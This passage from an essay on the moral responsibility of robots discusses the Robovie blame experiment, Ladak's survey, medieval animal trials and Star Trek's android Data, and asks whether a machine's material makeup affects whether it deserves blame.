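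Ladak and colleagues asked about each system in general, without varying whether anyone had programmed it to do harm, so their results don't show whether people would blame the fighting robot less if they learned that its designer wanted the attack. A new version of the Robovie experiment could test a similar question. After the argument about the score, researchers could tell half the students that a programmer had instructed the robot to say "five" however many items they found, and the other half that it had learned to undercount by itself.

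A researcher in another room was controlling Robovie, although 71% of the students thought it was acting on its own. Those who blamed Robovie were therefore blaming it for someone else's decisions. Their reactions show that a machine that talks and argues can make people angry, but not that it deserved their anger. Medieval courts had pigs executed for murder, and one sentenced a rooster to death for laying an egg. Even someone who thinks responsibility depends on our practices can reject these verdicts, because the courts were mistaken about what the animals could understand.

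Reluctance to blame a robot is no better as evidence. Champagne notes that *Star Trek* needed a whole episode to establish whether Data, an android, could deserve praise or blame, while everyone took for granted that Worf, an alien, could. He thinks this reveals a deep preference for flesh. But if Data understands why it is wrong to attack a harmless man, and can stop himself as easily as Worf can, being made of metal doesn't seem to excuse him.
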